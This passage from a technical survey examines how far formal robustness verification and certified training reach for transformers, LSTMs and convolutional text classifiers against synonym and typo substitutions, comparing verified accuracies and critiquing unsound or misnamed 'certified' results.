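| SST, 2 | no division | 83.5% | 0.315 | 0.63 |
| SST, 2 | none | 83.5% | 0.306 | 0.61 |
| Yelp, 1 | standard | 91.7% | 0.019 | 15.38 |
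| Yelp, 1 | no division | 91.5% | 0.483 | 1.01 |
| Yelp, 1 | none | 91.4% | 0.447 | 0.91 |
| Yelp, 2 | standard | 92.0% | 0.002 | 15.51 |
| Yelp, 2 | no division | 91.5% | 0.149 | 1.10 |
| Yelp, 2 | none | 91.5% | 0.154 | 1.04 |

Removing the division in layer normalization makes the certified radius 35 times as large for the one-layer SST model and about 100 times as large for the two-layer model. Removing the mean subtraction as well makes little further difference, so the division causes the small radii. The change lowers accuracy by at most half a percentage point on Yelp and not at all on SST.

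The distance to the nearest label-changing word, however, fell from 15.63 to 0.66. Taken at face value, that would make the changed model far more fragile, so the 35-fold increase does not mean a 35-fold gain in robustness.

A difference in scale probably explains much of this. The standard architecture normalizes the word vectors directly after the embedding layer, and a vector of 256 entries with a standard deviation of 1 has length √256 = 16. The four standard models, which cover two datasets and two depths, all have distances between 15.4 and 15.7, as expected if normalization fixed the length of the perturbed vectors. This is an inference from the numbers, but it is hard to see why four separately trained models would otherwise agree so closely.

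Dividing each radius by the distance in the last column removes the scale. For the one-layer SST model, the certified radius rises from 0.08% of that distance to 69%. This leaves the following ranges for the true limit of robustness:

- With standard normalization, it is between 0.08% and 100% of the distance.
- Without the division, it is between 69% and 100%.

The first range contains the second, so the standard model could be much less robust than the changed one, equally robust, or slightly more robust. The experiment proves that the changed model is easier to check. Finding out whether it is also more robust would require attacking both models directly in embedding space. If an attack flipped the standard model's prediction at 1% of the distance, removing the division would have made the classifier itself more robust. If no attack succeeded below 70%, the change would mainly have made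 the model easier to verify.

The result also doesn't apply to BERT as published. BERT-base has 25 layer normalizations, one after the embeddings and two in each layer, and Google trained all its weights with the division in place. Removing the division changes the input to every later step, so the model would need retraining. Shi and colleagues used small models, so their results don't show whether a BERT pretrained without the division would reach its usual accuracy.

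A verifier can also keep the division in layer normalization and use the bound it guarantees. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026; not the group behind GaLileo) takes this approach. After normalization, the d entries of a vector sum to zero and their squares sum to at most d, so no entry can exceed √(d − 1) before the learned rescaling, however large the perturbation. For BERT-base, this bound is 27.7.

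In a two-layer toy transformer with vectors of eight entries, the cap reduced the average width of the output bounds at ε = 0.1 from 4,481 to 8.3. But the cap does not shrink with the perturbation. On a toy model with vectors of 128 entries, the full method gave an average width of 233 at ε = 0.01 and 234 at ε = 0.1, so the bounds carry almost no information about the perturbation.

### Sparsemax and exact verification

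Liao, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Are Transformers More Robust?*, replaced softmax with sparsemax, another function that turns scores into weights. Sparsemax subtracts a threshold τ from every score and sets negative results to zero:

pᵢ = max(uᵢ − τ, 0),

where τ is the number that makes the weights add up to 1. For scores of 0.6, 0.2 and −0.9, τ is −0.1 and the weights are 0.7, 0.3 and 0. Softmax would give 0.53, 0.35 and 0.12.

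Sparsemax is piecewise linear, like a ReLU. It is linear once we know which scores get a positive weight, so a solver can treat it exactly by splitting into cases. Attention still contains products, which Liao and colleagues write as quadratic equations. They also leave out the division in layer normalization, for the same reason as Shi and colleagues. A commercial solver, Gurobi, then looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label. If it finishes, the size of that perturbation is the true limit of robustness, up to numerical tolerance.

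The drawback is that the verified transformer is small. It has one layer with two attention heads of four entries each, and eight units in the feed-forward part. For lane-departure warning, it uses ten time steps of driving data, with 14 features each, to predict whether a car is about to leave its lane and on which side. Only the last time step may change. Even so, the verification problem has about 2,500 binary variables and 700 quadratic constraints.

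On five test points, a run without speed-ups took 2,367 seconds on average, and some runs hit the one-hour limit. Two speed-ups reduced the average to 223 seconds. One computes tighter ranges for the attention weights, using the same corners of the score intervals as GaLileo. The other searches the perturbation region in thin shells, starting close to the original input.

The encoding sorts each row of scores, which takes n² yes-or-no variables for a row of n scores. With ten time steps and two heads, sorting accounts for 2,000 of the variables. A sparsemax version of BERT-base would need about 4.7 million for a sentence of 32 word pieces. The solver's running time can grow exponentially with the number of these variables.

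An exact method allows architectures to be compared without distortion from loose bounds. Liao and colleagues compared their transformer with a feed-forward network of similar size. The transformer was more robust on 26 of 60 test points, less robust on 32, and tied on two, a split that chance alone would often produce. In a second test, with five networks of each kind and 20 points per network, the feed-forward networks were robust on all 100 points at an ℓ1 distance of 0.01, while the transformers were robust on 69. The transformer was more accurate, however, at 98.3% against 97.5%.

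None of this concerns text. Encouragingly, sparsemax and softmax transformers were about equally accurate on the driving task (98.5% and 98.6% with two layers and no division). But BERT's queries and keys were trained for softmax, so replacing it with sparsemax would again mean training a different model.

### BERT-tiny with its own operations

Zhang and colleagues use an existing pretrained network, BERT-tiny, without changing its operations. It has two layers, two attention heads and 128-dimensional vectors. After fine-tuning on SST, its validation accuracy was only 71.1%, about 22 percentage points below BERT-base's test accuracy.

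Most of their paper is about certifying how attention heads behave, but an appendix verifies the label. Instead of carrying bounds through the network layer by layer, the method approximates the whole network by a straight line at the original sentence. Let m be the margin there and g its gradient with respect to the embeddings. If every entry can move by up to ε, the margin stays above

m − ε‖g‖₁ − R,

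where ‖g‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values in g, and R limits how far the true margin can depart from the straight line. These are the results for 100 sentences of eight word pieces, with all positions perturbed at once under the ℓ∞ norm:

| ε (ℓ∞) | Reported as certified | Attack found no flip |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | 98% | 99% |
| 0.001 | 97% | 98% |
| 0.002 | 95% | 98% |

Each sentence took 0.7 seconds. The shares are not verified accuracies, though they look high next to the results in the earlier sections. The model has 71.1% accuracy but classified every sentence tested correctly, so the sentences were not a random sample. If they are typical of the sentences the model gets right, its verified accuracy at ε = 0.002 would be about 68%.

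The perturbations are also very small. The two closest words in BERT-tiny's vocabulary are 0.030 apart under the ℓ∞ norm, and the median word is 0.106 from its nearest neighbour. An ε of 0.002 is 7% of the first distance and 2% of the second, so the region around a word contains no replacement word.

The bigger problem is R, which is valid only if it allows for the largest change in the gradient anywhere in the region, which here has 1,024 dimensions. The method samples 30 points, takes the largest change among them, adds an allowance for curvature, and multiplies by a safety factor of 1.5. An unsampled point may have a larger change, so the result is an estimate of a certificate and doesn't prove anything about the sentence.

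A certificate needs an R at least as large as the true remainder. Zhang and colleagues defend their sampled estimate of R by noting that it never exceeded 1.33% of a closed-form upper bound on a small test model, but being far below a valid upper bound is no evidence that the estimate is large enough. Their better argument is that no attack broke a reported certificate in 300 tests on BERT-tiny.

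But attacks broke some certificates when Zhang and colleagues applied the method to GPT-2 small, a 12-layer language model. The task there was to prove that the most likely next word piece stays the same, and the method used a second sampled estimate to rule out most of the vocabulary. With a safety factor of 1.5 on that estimate, the verifier certified two prompts for which a stronger attack then changed the prediction. Raising the factor to 2.0 removed both failures and lowered the certified share at ε = 0.002 from 54% to 40%. Adjusting the factor until the known counterexamples disappear doesn't rule out unknown ones, and the BERT-tiny results still depend on a factor of 1.5.

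Another result in the paper is harder to reconcile with its claim that all certificates are sound. The researchers tried to certify, in 480 cases, that an attention head in GPT-2's first layer keeps at least a fifth of its weight on a given word. At ε = 0.005, they report certificates for 85.4% of the cases, but the property survived their own attack in only 44.8%. They say a similar gap at ε = 0.001 arose because the attack found perturbations that break the property in cases the verifier had certified, which can't happen if the verifier is sound. If both percentages at ε = 0.005 refer to the same cases, at least 195 of those certificates are false. The certificates cover attention weights, not labels, but the discrepancy is a reason to treat the label results with caution.

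For comparison, Zhang and colleagues ran α-CROWN, which computes genuine bounds. It could not handle the original BERT-tiny, so they rewrote softmax in an equivalent form and replaced GELU, the smooth variant of ReLU that BERT uses, with x·sigmoid(1.702x). The two functions never differ by more than about 0.02, but the modified model classified only 90% of the evaluation sentences correctly. On ten sentences, α-CROWN certified nine at ε = 0.0005, nine at 0.001 and eight at 0.002, taking 11 to 12 seconds per sentence.

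A result of eight out of ten sentences is compatible with a true share between 44% and 97%. Still, the certificates for this near-copy of BERT-tiny are stricter than those for BERT-tiny itself, which depend on sampling.

### A polynomial student of TinyBERT

*BernBRS* (Albool and Shoukry, 2026) departs further from the original model by replacing part of it with a network designed for verification. It starts from TinyBERT, the four-layer model that BuFFeT also handles, and trains a "student" network to imitate TinyBERT's last layer and classifier. The student uses Bernstein polynomials as activation functions. It has three attention heads with a polynomial gate in place of softmax, followed by two groups of polynomial neurons (300 and 312).

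Bernstein polynomials are convenient because their coefficients give bounds directly. At every point of its interval, such a polynomial is a weighted average of its coefficients with nonnegative weights, so its value lies between the lowest and the highest coefficient. On the interval from −1 to 1, z² written in this form has the coefficients 1, −1 and 1, which give a lower bound of −1 and an upper bound of 1, although the true minimum is 0. Splitting the interval at zero gives the coefficients 1, 0, 0 on the left and 0, 0, 1 on the right, and both ranges are then exact.

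BernBRS starts from a label and bounds the set of inputs that receive it. It repeatedly splits the input region and returns an inner and an outer set. Every input in the inner set provably gets the label, and no input outside the outer set does. Inputs in the outer set but not the inner set are undecided. The inner set's coverage depends heavily on the network. For CIFAR-10 image classifiers with four layers of 500 neurons, it covered 48% of the inputs that receive the label for one type of Bernstein network and 2% for another.

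For the text experiment, Albool and Shoukry took 50 SST development sentences and kept the 43 that TinyBERT and the student both classified correctly. In each sentence, they let every one of the 312 entries in one word's embedding move by up to one standard deviation. They then collected every candidate word whose embedding fell within these ranges, 6,321 in total or about 147 per sentence. BernBRS proved that substituting any of 6,320 of these words leaves the student's label unchanged. TinyBERT kept its label for all 6,321.

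The certificate does not extend to TinyBERT, partly because the student network only imitates it. The student agrees with TinyBERT on 99.2% of the development sentences, or all but about seven of 872, but this was measured on unperturbed text, and nothing bounds the difference between the two networks elsewhere in the box. Albool and Shoukry state explicitly that their guarantee applies only to the student.

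The other limitation is that the box leaves out part of what a real word substitution does. It varies only the 312 numbers in the word's vector at the input of the last layer, after three layers of attention, and keeps the vectors at all other positions fixed. If someone replaced the word in the sentence, the first three layers would change those other vectors too.

Running TinyBERT on the 6,321 edited sentences gives stronger evidence about TinyBERT than the proof about the student does, because checking each sentence in a finite list settles the question without a student. The list includes substitutions such as "ruthless" for "brutal" in "jones does offer a brutal form of charisma", where the label stays positive. The proof also covers the infinitely many vectors between the words, but only for the student.

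### The distance to BERT-base

The total number of parameters understates how much smaller these networks are. BERT-base has about 110 million parameters and BERT-tiny has 4.4 million, a ratio of 25. But most of BERT-tiny's parameters are word embeddings, which a verifier only has to look up. The layers, whose outputs it has to bound, contain about 85 million parameters in BERT-base and 0.4 million in BERT-tiny, a ratio of more than 200. The table gives the layer parameter count for each network, calculated from its dimensions.

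| Network | Layers | Vector length | Parameters in the layers | What has been certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparsemax transformer | 1 | 14 | under 1,000 | exact limits, driving data |
| SST model without the division | 3 | 256 | 1.6 million | radii for one or two words |
| BERT-tiny | 2 | 128 | 0.4 million | labels, with a sampled remainder |
| BERT-tiny with GELU replaced | 2 | 128 | 0.4 million | labels of up to 9 in 10 sentences |
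| TinyBERT | 4 | 312 | 4.6 million | radii for one word, from BuFFeT |
| GPT-2 small | 12 | 768 | 85 million | next word piece, with sampled estimates |
| BERT-base | 12 | 768 | 85 million | nothing by these methods |

The Bernstein student is missing from the table because it replaces only one layer of TinyBERT and takes the output of the other three as given.

Depth alone does not prevent verification. Zhang and colleagues describe earlier work in which Ladner and colleagues propagated polynomial zonotopes, a curved version of the zonotopes in DeepT, through classifiers with up to ten layers. Those classifiers had far fewer than a million parameters, and the follow-up work excluded models of BERT's size as intractable.

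None of these experiments provides a useful deterministic certificate for an unmodified BERT-base. Shi and colleagues left BERT out in 2020, and in September 2026 Zhang and colleagues wrote that set-based methods, which include zonotopes, had still not scaled to pretrained transformers, even for outputs. They also knew of no earlier end-to-end verification of a model with 124 million parameters, the size of GPT-2 small. They may have missed some work, but their statement is consistent with everything in the table.

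Their GPT-2 experiment uses the model closest in size to BERT-base, with the same depth and width. They report certificates for 98% of 50 prompts at ε = 0.0005, 92% at 0.001 and 40% at 0.002. These certificates rely on sampled estimates, so they are not proofs. A proof would need valid bounds instead, and their closed-form bound is much too loose. In a toy transformer with vectors of eight entries, it allows a remainder of 249 after three layers at ε = 0.01, where sampling suggests 0.22. For comparison, the average margin left after perturbation in the BERT-tiny experiment was about 1.5.

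## Certified training: verified accuracy and what it costs

Certified training keeps the architecture but trains the network to minimise a computed upper bound on the worst-case loss. This steers it towards weights that can be verified with little compute. The highest published verified accuracy for a transformer trained this way on SST appears to be 77.4%, against up to six synonym replacements per sentence. The model's standard accuracy is 78.5%, compared with 82.0% for the same architecture after ordinary training.

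Like DeepT's synonym experiment, most of this work certifies word replacements from fixed lists instead of balls around an embedding.

### A loss that includes the worst case

Ordinary training minimises the cross-entropy loss, which for two classes is log(1 + e⁻ᵐ), where m is the margin. Certified training adds a second term, computed from the verifier's bounds. This term gives the correct class the lowest score that the bounds allow and the wrong class the highest:

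loss = κ · L(actual scores) + (1 − κ) · L(worst-case scores).

Cross-entropy falls as the margin grows, so the second term is never smaller than the true worst-case loss. Huang, Stanforth and colleagues (2019), in *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation*, start with κ = 1, which is ordinary training, and lower it steadily to 0.25. (They are a different group from the Huang and colleagues who tested averaged planes.)

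For example, suppose the two-neuron network from the first section scores the correct class as a + 0.2 and the wrong class as b. At ε = 0.8, IBP puts the correct score between 0.4 and 2.0 and the wrong score between 0 and 0.8. The worst-case margin under these bounds is therefore 0.4 − 0.8 = −0.4.

- The ordinary loss, at a margin of 1.2, is 0.26.
- The worst-case loss from IBP, at a margin of −0.4, is 0.91.
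- The true worst-case loss, at a margin of 0.4, is 0.51.

With κ = 0.25, the example network's total loss is 0.75. A classifier that ignores its input and always gives both classes the same score has a loss of log 2 ≈ 0.69 in both terms, so its total is also 0.69. This is lower than the example network's total, even though the example network is correct and robust at this input. When the bounds are too loose, certified training can therefore favor a classifier that ignores its input.

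Starting with small perturbations makes this collapse less likely. In *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) compute an interval for each entry of a word's vector, covering that entry's values across all the word's replacements. They then shrink the interval towards the original value by a factor ε, which here is a fraction between 0 and 1, not a radius. If the original entry is 0.2 and the replacements range from 0 to 0.5, the interval at ε = 0.5 runs from 0.1 to 0.35. Training raises ε gradually from 0 to 1, then continues at ε = 1. Using ε = 1 from the start lowered the certified accuracy of their convolutional network by five percentage points.

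IBP is very loose on ordinarily trained networks, but it can be almost exact on networks trained with it, because the training adapts the weights to the bound. Suppose training can adjust a weight w on the second neuron of the example, so that the wrong score is w·b. For every w between 0 and 1, the true minimum margin at ε = 0.8 is 0.4, while IBP computes 0.4 − 0.8w. Lowering w from 1 to 0 therefore raises the IBP bound from −0.4 to the true value of 0.4.

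But the classifier has changed. With w = 1, the margin levels off at 1.2 for positive x because b cancels the growth of a, whereas with w = 0 the margin keeps growing. If accurate classification depends on the levelling off, training will reduce either accuracy or the provable margin. IBP does not account for cancellation between neurons, so training with it discourages every function that relies on cancellation, including robust ones.

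### A transformer and an LSTM on SST

*Automatic Perturbation Analysis for Scalable Certified Robustness and Beyond* (Xu, Shi and colleagues, 2020) reports the central experiment. It introduced auto_LiRPA, a library that derives linear bounds for a network automatically, much as standard software derives gradients. Researchers previously had to derive the bounds by hand for each new architecture.

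Their transformer has one layer and four attention heads. Like Shi and colleagues, they leave out the division in layer normalization. They compare it with a one-layer bidirectional LSTM, a recurrent network that processes a sentence word by word and updates an internal state at each step. Both models use vectors of 64 entries and accept at most 32 words.

Xu and colleagues build each word's synonym set with the procedure of Jia and colleagues. It takes the word's eight nearest neighbours among word vectors that place synonyms close together and antonyms far apart. It then removes any replacement that lowers the sentence's log-likelihood under a language model by more than 5. The adversary may replace up to six words.

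Linear bounds make this limit easy to enforce. The lower bound on the margin is a sum with one term per position, so each replacement changes it by a fixed amount. Xu and colleagues find the worst choice of replacements with dynamic programming, which gives the same result as adding up the six largest reductions.

IBP cannot use the limit on how many words may change in these models. Even if only one word may change, it could be any word, so every position needs its full interval. Together, these intervals also cover the sentences in which every word changes, so an IBP certificate holds for any number of replacements.

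Training with linear bounds at every step would take a lot of computation, so Xu and colleagues use IBP for the ranges inside the network and work backwards only from the final output. They blend the resulting linear bound with the pure IBP bound, lowering the linear bound's weight from 1 to 0 over the first ten epochs and using IBP alone for the remaining 15. In a variant, they keep the linear bound throughout and train against a single replacement.

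| Model | Training | Standard accuracy | Verified, 1 replacement | Verified, 6 replacements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | ordinary, verified with IBP | 82.0% | 0.6% | 0.6% |
| Transformer | ordinary, verified with linear bounds | 82.0% | 65.0% | 38.7% |
| Transformer | IBP | 78.4% | 76.6% | 76.6% |
| Transformer | linear bounds, then IBP | 78.5% | 77.4% | 77.4% |
| Transformer | linear bounds throughout | 79.2% | 77.0% | 73.9% |
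| LSTM | ordinary, verified with IBP | 84.9% | 0.6% | 0.6% |
| LSTM | ordinary, verified with linear bounds | 84.9% | 0% | 0% |
| LSTM | IBP | 79.8% | 76.2% | 76.2% |
| LSTM | linear bounds, then IBP | 79.4% | 76.6% | 76.6% |
| LSTM | linear bounds throughout | 81.7% | 77.3% | 72.0% |

The rows for IBP and for linear bounds followed by IBP are averages over five runs trained for six replacements. The other rows each give a single figure.

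Certified training lowers the transformer's standard accuracy by 3.5 percentage points and doubles its verified accuracy at six replacements, from 38.7% to 77.4%. It lowers the LSTM's standard accuracy by 5.5 points and raises its verified accuracy from almost zero to 76.6%. The LSTM's drop in standard accuracy is less certain because that accuracy varies by about 1.5 points between runs.

After this certified training, failed proofs are no longer the main limit on the transformer's verified accuracy. Its figures correspond to about 390 misclassified sentences among SST's 1,821 test sentences, and only about 20 that are classified correctly but not certified. A perfect verifier could therefore raise verified accuracy by at most 1.1 points, and any larger improvement has to come from classifying more sentences correctly.

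Using linear bounds early in training raises the transformer's verified accuracy by 0.8 points over pure IBP, several times the variation between runs. The LSTM's gain of 0.4 points is well within its own variation between runs.

The variant that keeps linear bounds throughout training has higher standard accuracy in both models, but its verified accuracy drops as the number of replacements grows. Its training covers at most one replacement, whereas the other models finish with epochs of pure IBP, which cover any number.

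These results do not show how much of the increase from 38.7% to 77.4% comes from greater robustness and how much comes from easier proofs. To separate the two, researchers need the true share of robust sentences, which they can find by testing every allowed variant of each sentence.

### Convolutional networks on SST

Huang and colleagues did this in 2019 for a shallow convolutional network on SST. They drew synonyms from a paraphrase database and kept only replacements with the same part of speech. With up to three replacements, no test sentence had more than 5,136 variants, so the researchers could check them all. They also ran a character-level version, in which up to three letters could each change to a neighbour on the keyboard, giving up to 1.4 million variants of a sentence.

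They also made IBP respect the limit on replacements. For a limit of three, they take every sentence that differs from the original in one word and move it three times as far from the original in embedding space. Any sentence with three replacements is then the average of three of these points, so the region spanned by the points and the original sentence contains every allowed variant. The first convolutional layer is linear up to its activation function, so the verifier can compute the layer's exact range over this region by evaluating it at the corners.

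The trick depends on a first layer that combines several positions. Xu and colleagues point out that in a transformer whose first layer treats positions separately, the trick would only widen each word's interval and give a worse result than letting every word change.

| Training | Synonyms: standard | Synonyms: under attack | Synonyms: all variants | Typos: standard | Typos: under attack | Typos: all variants |
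|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.8% | 71.3% | 69.8% | 79.8% | 36.5% | 10.3% |
| Random variants added | 85.4% | 72.7% | 71.6% | 79.8% | 37.8% | 13.7% |
| Adversarial | 85.0% | 76.8% | 74.6% | 79.0% | 74.9% | 25.8% |
| Certified (IBP) | 81.7% | 77.2% | 76.5% | 74.2% | 73.1% | 73.1% |

The columns for all variants give the share of test sentences that the model classifies correctly in every allowed version. These are verified accuracies, because the list of versions is finite and every one was checked. IBP can certify at most this many sentences. Huang and colleagues plot the share that IBP certifies as curves and say that it comes close to the exhaustive result for the character model trained with IBP.

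For synonyms, certified training lowers standard accuracy by 3.1 points and makes the model robust on another 6.7% of the sentences. For typos, it lowers standard accuracy by 5.6 points and makes the model robust on another 62.8%. The typo results also show that testing with an attack can overstate robustness. Adversarial training gives 74.9% robust accuracy against HotFlip, an attack that uses gradients to choose which symbols to swap, but only 25.8% under the exhaustive check.

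The choice of word vectors also affects the bounds. When Huang and colleagues switched to vectors that place synonyms closer together, the share of sentences that IBP could verify rose by up to 33.2% for an ordinarily trained model. Standard accuracy fell slightly.

### Long reviews in which every word can change

Jia and colleagues tested a harder setting. Their IMDB film reviews can be hundreds of words long, and the adversary may replace every word that has synonyms. The median review has 10³¹ variants, too many to check. The researchers therefore bounded the true robust accuracy on 1,000 test reviews. The lower bound is the share that IBP certifies, and the upper bound is the share still classified correctly after a genetic attack, which repeatedly combines and alters promising variants.

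| Model | Training | Certified by IBP | Correct under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | ordinary | 0.1% | 7.9% |
| Convolutional | random variants added | 0.3% | 35.2% |
| Convolutional | certified | 74.2% | 75.0% |
| Bag of words | certified | 68.9% | 70.5% |
| LSTM | certified | 63.0% | 64.7% |

For the convolutional network trained with IBP, verified accuracy is only 0.8 points below accuracy under attack, so the bound is nearly tight. Certifying the 1,000 reviews took five seconds, while the attack took more than three hours. The network's standard accuracy fell from 89% to 81%. An epoch of certified training took two to four times as long as an ordinary one.

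Making a model treat synonyms as the same word would be simpler, but it can erase the distinctions the model needs to classify sentiment. When Jia and colleagues grouped each word with its neighbours, their neighbours, and so on, one group contained 19,122 of the 50,000 words in the vocabulary, including "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible".

Certified training worked when a small trainable layer transformed each word vector before IBP computed the intervals. This layer lets training arrange the vectors so that a box fits tightly around each synonym set. Without it, or with the intervals computed before it, the convolutional network never exceeded 52.2% certified accuracy on the development set.

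### Can the gap to transformers be read off?

The SST results for convolutional networks and transformers are similar but not directly comparable. Huang and colleagues' convolutional network loses 3.1 points of standard accuracy and reaches a verified accuracy of 76.5%, while Xu and colleagues' transformer loses 3.5 points and reaches 77.4%. The synonym lists come from different sources, and Huang and colleagues allow up to three replacements while Xu and colleagues allow up to six. Huang and colleagues' figure is also exact because it comes from checking every variant, whereas a bound can underestimate robust accuracy.

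Jia and colleagues' eight-point loss is not comparable with either, because their reviews are far longer and every word may change. A larger loss is therefore weak evidence about the architecture.

Comparisons within a single study are more informative than comparisons across studies. In Xu and colleagues' experiment, the transformer did slightly better than the LSTM on the same synonym sets. Jia and colleagues also used certified training on models that decide whether one sentence follows from another. A model that uses attention between the two sentences reached 72.4% certified accuracy, and a bag-of-words model reached 72.7%. One layer of attention therefore doesn't seem to make certified training much harder.

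Depth is a bigger problem because, on ordinarily trained transformers, IBP's certified radius shrinks by a factor of several hundred with each layer, leaving certified training with almost no useful signal at the start. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022) lists no result for IBP on BERT because the intervals grow exponentially with depth until they are useless.

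Image transformers are similarly limited. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) includes a benchmark of transformers with deliberately few layers and attention heads. Its designers trained the networks mainly on attacked images and added an IBP term for only one network.

### ARC-Tran: edits that change the length

Synonym replacement keeps the number of words fixed. *A One-Layer Decoder-Only Transformer is a Two-Layer RNN* (Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni, 2024) certifies robustness to edits that also make a sentence longer. Its method, ARC-Tran, applies to decoder-only transformers, where, unlike in BERT, each position attends only to itself and earlier positions.

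ARC-Tran computes attention one word at a time. Let s be the score of the new word, v its value, f the attention output so far, and g the logarithm of the sum of the exponentiated scores so far. With σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), the updates are

new f = v · σ(s − g) + f · σ(g − s)

new g = log(eᵍ + eˢ).

The result is identical to ordinary attention. For example, if two words have scores of 0 and 2, the second word gets the weight σ(2) = 0.88, as it does with softmax.

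This form keeps the verifier from combining edits that cannot occur together. For example, if an adversary may replace only one of two words and the verifier stored an interval for each word's key, the intervals would also cover the sentence with both words replaced. ARC-Tran needs only the latest values of f and g, and it keeps separate intervals for them depending on which edits have already been made. It also recalculates the position part of each embedding when an edit moves a word.

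The model tested on SST has one layer, two attention heads and no layer normalization. The adversary may replace up to two words with synonyms and duplicate up to two words.

| Training | Standard accuracy | Certified by ARC-Tran | Correct on all variants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 79.9% | 9.1% | 63.3% |
| Random variants added | 80.5% | 9.0% | 67.3% |
| HotFlip variants added | 79.8% | 14.2% | 71.2% |
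| Certified (ARC-Tran) | 79.2% | 64.8% | 72.7% |

This table resolves the question left open by Xu and colleagues' results, at least for this model. Certified training raises the certified share by 55.7 points, but raises the share of sentences on which the model is truly robust by only 9.4 points. Most of the improvement comes from proving robustness that the ordinary model already had.

The bounds remain looser than in the synonym-only experiments. The trained model is robust on another 7.9% of the sentences that ARC-Tran cannot certify. Standard accuracy falls by 0.7 points, or about 13 test sentences, which is too small a difference to distinguish from chance in a single comparison.

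Neither Liu and colleagues nor Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi report verified accuracy against synonym replacement on SST for their newer verifiers, so ARC-Tran's 64.8% appears to be the most recent such figure for a transformer trained for certification.

### Scores that are not verified accuracies

Some recent papers use the word "certified" for a different measurement. Bouri, Erradi and Saoud (2026), in *S-GBT*, train LSTMs and convolutional networks with a penalty on how quickly the output can change. One part of the penalty limits the first derivatives of the network and the other limits the second derivatives, which measure how quickly the first ones change. Given valid limits M and T on the two kinds of derivative, a perturbation with entries δⱼ changes output i by at most

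Σⱼ Mᵢⱼ|δⱼ| + ½ Σⱼₖ Tᵢⱼₖ|δⱼ||δₖ|.

This inequality could provide certificates, but the published robustness scores come from attacks. On Yahoo! Answers, a dataset for classifying questions by topic, a convolutional network had 90.7% accuracy under one attack, which Bouri and colleagues call "certified robust accuracy". The attack was tested on 1,000 examples that the network had already classified correctly.

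Because of this way of counting, the convolutional network's reported accuracy under attack on IMDB (up to 92.3%) can exceed its standard accuracy (79.4%). The 83.0% reported under the genetic attack corresponds to about 66% of all reviews.

The comparison with IBP may also be uneven. Bouri and colleagues list 76.0% for an IBP-trained convolutional network under the genetic attack, close to the 75.0% that Jia and colleagues measured over all reviews. Jia and colleagues' result would be about 93% if it counted only reviews that the model first classified correctly. The similarity between the first two figures suggests that the IBP figure counts all reviews while the S-GBT figure does not, although differences between the attacks could also contribute.

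An earlier version of the method has the same problem. Bouri and Saoud (2025), in *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP*, claim 84.3% "certified robust accuracy" on IMDB, but the 2026 paper lists the same number as accuracy under attack. Accuracy under attack is only an upper bound on robust accuracy, so none of these figures belongs in a table of verified accuracies.

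### Training runs that collapse

A genuine verified accuracy can also mislead if the classifier ignores its input. In *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts*, Xie and Alanwar (2026) used IBP to train several kinds of network on IMDB against synonym replacement. Two recurrent networks, an LSTM and a GRU, ended up predicting the same class for every review. Both have a standard and certified accuracy of 47.4%. The certificates are valid because no synonym replacement can change a constant prediction.

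Intervals can widen quickly in these networks even when the true effect of a perturbation fades. In Xie and Alanwar's ordinarily trained LSTMs and GRUs, intervals widen by a factor of about 1.2 to 2.3 per word in the median review. The loss then favours a constant classifier, as in the two-neuron example.

Averaging over runs can hide such a collapse. Xie and Alanwar also fine-tuned the GRU with a different worst-case term in three runs. Two of the resulting models are constant classifiers, with certified accuracies of 52.6% and 47.4%. The third has 89.4% standard accuracy and 0% certified accuracy. The averages over the three runs are 63.1% standard and 33.3% certified accuracy.

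The minGRU, a simplified recurrent network whose gates do not depend on its previous state, reached only 67.6% standard and 52.3% certified accuracy in the initial study. In a later study, Xie and Alanwar raised its standard accuracy to about 84% by increasing the perturbations gradually during training, as Jia and colleagues had done. With an added loss term for long contexts and a limit on how long the network retains information, it reached 83.7% standard and about 75% certified accuracy on the reviews alone. That standard accuracy is 2.3 points below the 86.0% of an ordinarily trained minGRU.

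### The verified accuracies together

The accuracy cost in this table is the difference from ordinary training of the same architecture in the same study.

| Study | Model | Perturbation set | Standard accuracy | Accuracy cost | Verified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | transformer, ordinary training | SST, up to 6 synonyms | 82.0% | none | 38.7% |
| Xu and colleagues | transformer | SST, up to 6 synonyms | 78.5% | 3.5 points | 77.4% |
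| Xu and colleagues | LSTM | SST, up to 6 synonyms | 79.4% | 5.5 points | 76.6% |
| Zhang and colleagues, ARC-Tran | decoder-only transformer | SST, up to 2 synonyms and 2 duplications | 79.2% | 0.7 points | 64.8% |
| Huang and colleagues, 2019 | convolutional | SST, up to 3 synonyms | 81.7% | 3.1 points | 76.5%, all variants checked |
| Huang and colleagues, 2019 | convolutional | SST, up to 3 typos | 74.2% | 5.6 points | 73.1%, all variants checked |
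| Jia and colleagues | convolutional | IMDB, any number of synonyms | 81% | 8 points | 74.2% |
| Xie and Alanwar | convolutional | IMDB, any number of synonyms | 82.3% | 7.5 points | 52.8% |
| Xie and Alanwar | minGRU, later study | IMDB, any number of synonyms | 83.7% | 2.3 points | about 75% |
| Xie and Alanwar | LSTM | IMDB, any number of synonyms | 47.4% | 42.0 points | 47.4% |

The two convolutional networks on IMDB have similar standard accuracies, but their verified accuracies are 21 points apart. Both studies take up to eight neighbours for each word, but Jia and colleagues use a language model to discard unlikely replacements at test time, so their adversary has fewer options. The training procedures also differ, so it is unclear how much of the gap comes from each difference.

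### Is the accuracy cost inherent?

A trade-off is unavoidable if the perturbation sets of two sentences with opposite labels overlap. Any variant in both sets would have to receive both labels, so no classifier can be correct on every variant of both sentences. A certificate allows only one step from each original word, even though longer chains of neighbours connect "good" with "terrible". With synonym sets this small, overlaps between real sentences are probably too rare to explain a loss of three or four points.

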